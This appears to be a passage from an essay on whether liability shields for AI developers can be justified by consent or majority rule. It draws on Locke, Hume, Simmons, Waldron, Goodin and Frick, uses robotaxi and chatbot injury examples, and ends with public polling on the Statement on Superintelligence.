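The directive is harder to justify for an engineer who has studied the failure data, because it stops even this buyer from knowingly giving up a claim over lost photographs for a discount. A narrow exception seems reasonable for data and property, provided the company discloses how often the product fails and also sells it with full liability at a higher price. The exception should not extend to serious injury, where a mistake could leave the buyer unable to work. Ticking a box should not be enough to qualify for the exception, because companies would then make every customer do it.

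The directive does let some businesses make this kind of trade. A manufacturer that uses a small software company's program in a product can agree not to seek reimbursement from that company if the program causes harm. The injured person can still collect full compensation, so the agreement only changes which company bears the loss. The European Union justifies this exception as a way to support innovation by small companies.

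Higher costs could still keep some products off the market. Companies sometimes hold AI features back from Europe, as Apple did in 2024, though it blamed competition rules. A start-up with 2,000 customers would need €500 from each to cover a single €1 million injury, so it probably could not operate without insurance. Manufacturers of physical goods have been under the same ban since 1985 and still sell cars and kettles in Europe, which suggests that most companies can adapt. But European courts usually award less than American juries, so this is weaker evidence about what the AI LEAD Act would do.

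The Commission must report by December 2030 on the directive's costs and benefits and on whether companies can get insurance. The report should provide better evidence about prices and withdrawn products than either side has now.

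## Whether a majority can give up an injured minority's claims

A legislature that can stop companies from excluding liability by contract can also abolish that liability by statute. Some people who later lost their claims would have voted against the law, and others would have had no vote. Defenders of the law might argue that these people consented by living where the AI operates, or that a fair vote binds everyone, even those who didn't consent.

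### Consent by living somewhere

John Locke set out the classic argument from residence in *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He held that people are naturally free and that only their own consent can put them under a government. Few people ever promise to obey a government, so he added that anyone who owns or uses any part of a country's territory tacitly consents to its laws for as long as they do so. He counted owning land, lodging somewhere for a week and "barely travelling freely on the highway" as consent of this kind.

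By this reasoning, Elaine Herzberg consented to Arizona's laws by crossing the road in Tempe where Uber's test car killed her. But Arizona had no liability shield, so her consent would not have released Uber. A shield would have conflicted with Locke's view, stated in an earlier chapter, that a magistrate may pardon a crime but only the injured person can waive the compensation the wrongdoer owes. Locke also denied that parents can bind their children by any agreement.

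Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), replied that staying in a country implies consent only if people think they have a choice. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages cannot simply leave. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep. The man does not freely accept the captain's authority by staying on board, since he could leave only by jumping into the ocean and drowning. Moving away from a city with driverless cars is less drastic, but someone who moves can still lose a job and a home. Moving would not protect anyone from a stranger who uses a chatbot to plan an attack.

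Hume thought the truest tacit consent came from a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its laws. Someone who moves to San Francisco knowing about its robotaxis is in a similar position. That person has arguably agreed to have the cars on the road, but not to pay their own hospital bills if one hits them.

The philosopher A. John Simmons worked out when silence does count as consent. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, imagines a chairman who tells the board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, so everyone has agreed. Silence has this effect only under five conditions:

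1. People know that someone is asking for their consent.
2. They have a reasonable period in which to object, and know how to do it.
3. They know when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences for them.

Nobody asked Tempe's residents about Uber's cars, so their silence does not meet the first three conditions. San Francisco's residents could speak at a hearing, but the commission never proposed to treat silence as agreement. If residents can object only by moving, the fourth condition fails, and perhaps the fifth does too, because people cannot take their family and friends with them. Simmons concludes that, as states now work, residence is not consent, and he doubts that any formal procedure could make it so. He also denies that voting in an election is consent, because most voters do not intend to consent to anything.

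In *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, Davis (2017) defends Locke by treating tacit consent as a reasonable presumption that people can rebut. A resident who had testified against the robotaxis could easily rebut it. But someone who had never heard of the robotaxis would have to prove after an injury that they had not agreed, even though the developer or the state could have asked them beforehand.

### How a vote can bind people who never agreed

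Hume called consent the best foundation for government but thought it so rare that governments must also have another. Locke had argued earlier that once people form a community, the majority must be able to bind the rest, because unanimous agreement is "next to impossible" and a community that requires it cannot act.

Modern defenders of democratic authority mostly don't base it on consent. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* that laws must treat people as equals in ways they can see. He explains in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* that a democratic assembly does this by giving each person an equal say. Someone who ignores the result because they disagree with it puts their own judgment above everyone else's. Jeremy Waldron argues similarly in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that people disagree about justice and even about which rights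 they have, but still need common rules. Majority voting gives each person's opinion as much weight as it can have without outweighing anyone else's.

Legislatures also often change injury law without asking future victims. From 1927 onwards, more than half the American states passed "guest statutes", which stopped passengers from suing a driver who gave them a free ride and then crashed through ordinary carelessness. The US Supreme Court upheld Connecticut's version in *Silver v. Silver* (1929), although injured guests got nothing in return. California's Supreme Court struck down that state's version in *Brown v. Merlo* (1973) because it found no good reason to treat guests worse than paying passengers. Most of the other statutes have also been repealed or struck down. They show that a legislature may have the legal power to take away a minority's claims, but their history gives little reason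 to use it.

The best argument for the majority is that nobody knows in advance who will be injured. Waldron sees much less danger of tyranny when the people who lose a vote are not the same group as the people whose rights the vote concerns. Either a supporter or an opponent of a liability shield for robotaxis could be the next person a robotaxi hits. If both face the same danger, the majority also bears the burden it puts on others.

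That argument could show that injured people have a duty to respect the law, but it cannot show that those who opposed the law agreed to it. Some laws may not create even that duty. In *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, Viehoff discusses "authority gaps", where a state enforces a law that does not morally bind the people it covers. Making a law democratically may close some of these gaps. Where it does, an injured person should accept that a court must dismiss the case, but can still truthfully say that they never gave up the claim.

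### People the majority cannot speak for

Christiano argues that majority votes get their authority from people's equality, so a majority exceeds its authority when it denies that equality. Ten (2011), in *The Limits of Democratic Authority*, lists freedom of conscience, association and private pursuits among the rights that Christiano derives from equality. Compensation for injuries is not on that list, but Christiano also includes an economic minimum, and holds that a majority has less authority over a group that nearly always loses votes. A liability shield that left a paralysed person unable to pay for care would therefore exceed the majority's authority, unless public benefits provided the care. The majority could probably still limit damages for a broken wrist.

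Equal say also means little to people who have no vote. Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace its modern form to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who thought it was probably the best general principle available but worried about its implications. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in American elections. By the same reasoning, people in nearly every country could claim a say in American decisions about a chatbot used there.

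Robert Goodin accepts much of this conclusion in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). Giving a vote only to the people a decision actually affects is circular, because nobody knows who they are until after the vote. If a city rejects a robotaxi trial, for example, the cars injure no one. Goodin therefore includes everyone the decision might affect, which would mean giving "virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything". He knows this cannot happen and suggests that international law could instead require compensation for the people affected.

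Goodin therefore treats compensation as a substitute for a vote. A tourist hit by a robotaxi in San Francisco had no say over California's rules but can still sue under them. A liability shield would leave the tourist with neither a vote nor a claim. The same applies to a 15-year-old injured by a chatbot, who could not have voted on a measure such as OpenAI's California initiative. Parents can vote with their children's interests in mind, but people who own shares in the developer can also vote with their investments in mind.

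Critics think the all-affected principle covers too much. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* objects that the principle's supporters do not specify what is wrong with being affected. A baker who loses customers to a better bakery is affected, but hardly wronged. Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, would include only people affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the power to take. Another approach gives a vote to everyone subject to the law, but Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, argue that this approach needs the all-affected principle as a supplement. These disputes matter less for physical injuries than for commercial losses, because losing a leg is clearly a harm, and a legislature considering a liability shield can foresee that some people will suffer such injuries.

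### Whether a small risk to everyone is fair to the person it injures

Suppose that each year a robotaxi service benefits each of a city's 100,000 residents by $100 but injures one at random, who loses all their assets and future earnings, worth $5 million. Each resident's expected loss is $5 million ÷ 100,000 = $50, so everyone expects a net gain of $50. A fund could compensate the injured person with a $50 levy on each resident. If handling claims added 45 cents per dollar of compensation, as lawyers do in the vaccine programme, the levy would be $72.50.

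| | No compensation | Compensation, no handling costs | Compensation with handling costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each uninjured resident | +$100 | +$50 | +$27.50 |
| The injured resident | −$4,999,900 | +$50 | +$27.50 |
| Average | +$50 | +$50 | +$27.50 |

Philosophers disagree about whether the service is fair to the injured resident in the first column. T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that an action is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. He first held that a victim's objection is just as strong when the injury was unlikely. On that view, the injured resident could set a loss of nearly $5 million against other people's $100. Taken strictly, the view would forbid air travel and most roads, so Scanlon allowed risky activities if people take reasonable precautions. He later moved towards judging a risk by each person's prospects before the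 outcome is known.

Johann Frick defends judging by prospects in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). In one of his examples, a virus will kill a million children unless they get one of two vaccines. The first saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of complete protection but otherwise fails, so about 1,000 children will die. Frick thinks the second is the right choice because it offers every child better prospects. The robotaxi service also improves everyone's prospects, so it seems right to permit it.

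But permission to run the service does not settle who should pay for the injury. Frick adds that a plan with several stages must be justifiable at each stage, which explains why nobody may hold a lottery and then force the losers into deadly medical experiments. Refusing compensation is a later stage, when everyone knows who will bear the loss. The city would have to tell a particular person that saving each neighbour $50 matters more than their $5 million. This differs from the case of someone who goes without money after a fire because they chose to turn down fire insurance.

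Judging the shield by people's prospects does not favour it much either. Most people would give up $22.50 of average gain to avoid a small chance of ruin, which is why they buy insurance. Compensation would wipe out the gain only if handling claims cost as much as the awards.

John Oberdiek argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that a risk can wrong people even if it never injures them, because it takes away safe options. For instance, hidden traps in a field leave people no safe path across it, even if nobody steps on a trap. On this view, the city needs both a fund for victims and a reason to expose people to robotaxis.

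The example also assumed that everyone faces the same risk. Suppose 10,000 residents walk everywhere, gain only $20 each and include the person who gets hurt. Their expected loss is $500, so each is $480 worse off, while the other 90,000 gain $100 each. The city still gains $4.2 million overall, and if residents voted according to whether they gain or lose, the measure would pass by nine to one. Frick's argument does not apply here because the walkers' prospects get worse. If the 90,000 riders paid for compensation, each would pay about $56, excluding handling costs, and keep $44. The walkers would keep their $20.

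### Contracts that undo a majority's decisions

Terms of service are a problem for anyone who defends liability shields by appealing to majority rule. In *Boilerplate* (2013), the law professor Margaret Jane Radin argues that mass-market contracts undo rights that legislatures enacted, which she calls "democratic degradation". A company can take away millions of customers' legislated right to sue by adding a paragraph to a form. Illinois legislators did not pass the shield for AI developers, but if courts enforce a $100 cap in a developer's terms, the developer gets some of the same protection against claims by users who accepted it, without a vote.

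One reply is that legislatures mean many of their rules to be defaults, which people may change by agreement. A legislature can make a rule compulsory when it wants to, as the European Union did with liability for defective products. Arbitration clauses also have some democratic support, because Congress passed the 1925 law that protects them. Omri Ben-Shahar adds, in a 2014 review of Radin's book, that customers may prefer lower prices to rights they would seldom use.

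These replies work well for delivery dates and refunds. They are less convincing for serious injuries, because a default is useful only if the people who give it up know they are doing so, and almost nobody reads the terms. Radin's argument is strong where a company removes a right that legislators created to protect customers, but weaker where legislators deliberately left the matter to contract.

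### Consultation and power

A company or a city can also claim public agreement by pointing to meetings and surveys. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US housing department on public participation, ranked such exercises by how much power people have over the result. Her eight rungs run from manipulation up to citizen control.

| Arnstein's group | Rungs, from the bottom | A comparable case |
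|---|---|---|
| Non-participation | Manipulation, therapy | A developer holds a publicity event and counts the audience as supporters |
| Tokenism | Informing, consultation, placation | San Francisco's residents speak before the robotaxi vote |
| Citizen power | Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | A British licensing authority can refuse consent for a taxi-like pilot |

Key Haven's advisory vote on mosquitoes also counts as consultation. *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* illustrates the limits of consultation with a benevolent monarch who might consider all his subjects' interests and hear their pleas but give them no power.

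Researchers have made the same complaint about AI. Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of "participation-washing" in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). Fernando Delgado and colleagues found in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) that most projects consulted people on narrow questions and rarely let them share in the main decisions. For example, people might help choose a chatbot's tone but have no say in whether a school should use it.

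Consultation can still improve a product. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and the model trained on those rules showed less bias than one trained on the company's own rules. Giving residents more power is not always better, though. Arnstein herself acknowledged that officials do not all think alike and nor do poor residents, so a committee may not represent its neighbourhood.

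### What "strong public buy-in" would require

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far outperforms all humans at nearly every mental task, until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, launched the Statement on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). More than 50,000 people had signed it by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The Statement does not cover claims for compensation.

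The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults. In it, 64 percent said superhuman AI should never be developed or should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe, while 5 percent wanted it as quickly as possible. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* divides the 64 percent into 30 percent who said never and 34 percent who said only once it is safe.

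The institute surveyed only Americans, who are about 4 percent of humanity. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, overstated the survey's reach when he said that AI developers had not asked humanity whether what they were doing was acceptable, but "We did" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The survey is still decent evidence that the American public has not agreed to superintelligence. Similarly, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86 percent of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

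A poll would be a poor way to give permission, however. Even if support rose to 64 percent after a popular medical breakthrough, the people surveyed would not have considered a particular system or its risks, and they would have no way to withdraw their approval. Many respondents also did not want to decide for themselves. They ranked international scientific organisations first, and national government agencies a close second, among those who should determine the path of advanced AI.

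Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that the signatories had not explained how a ban would work, and that enforcing one worldwide might require a dangerously powerful global body. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, replied that people can establish that they oppose something before agreeing on a plan. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, pointed out that campaigners called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Both are fair defences of signing the Statement, but a government that adopted it would still have to decide when to lift the ban.

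A reasonable minimum would be a vote by elected legislators on a specific proposal, after independent scientists had published the evidence on safety, with the permission expiring on a set date. Other countries would need a say through a treaty, since their people would face the same danger. One of Mowshowitz's readers doubted that any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met such a standard. Probably none has, but most of them could not kill everyone. The majority can compensate an outvoted person who is hurt in a robotaxi crash, but nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation after human extinction, so the decision to go ahead would have to be justified without promising any.
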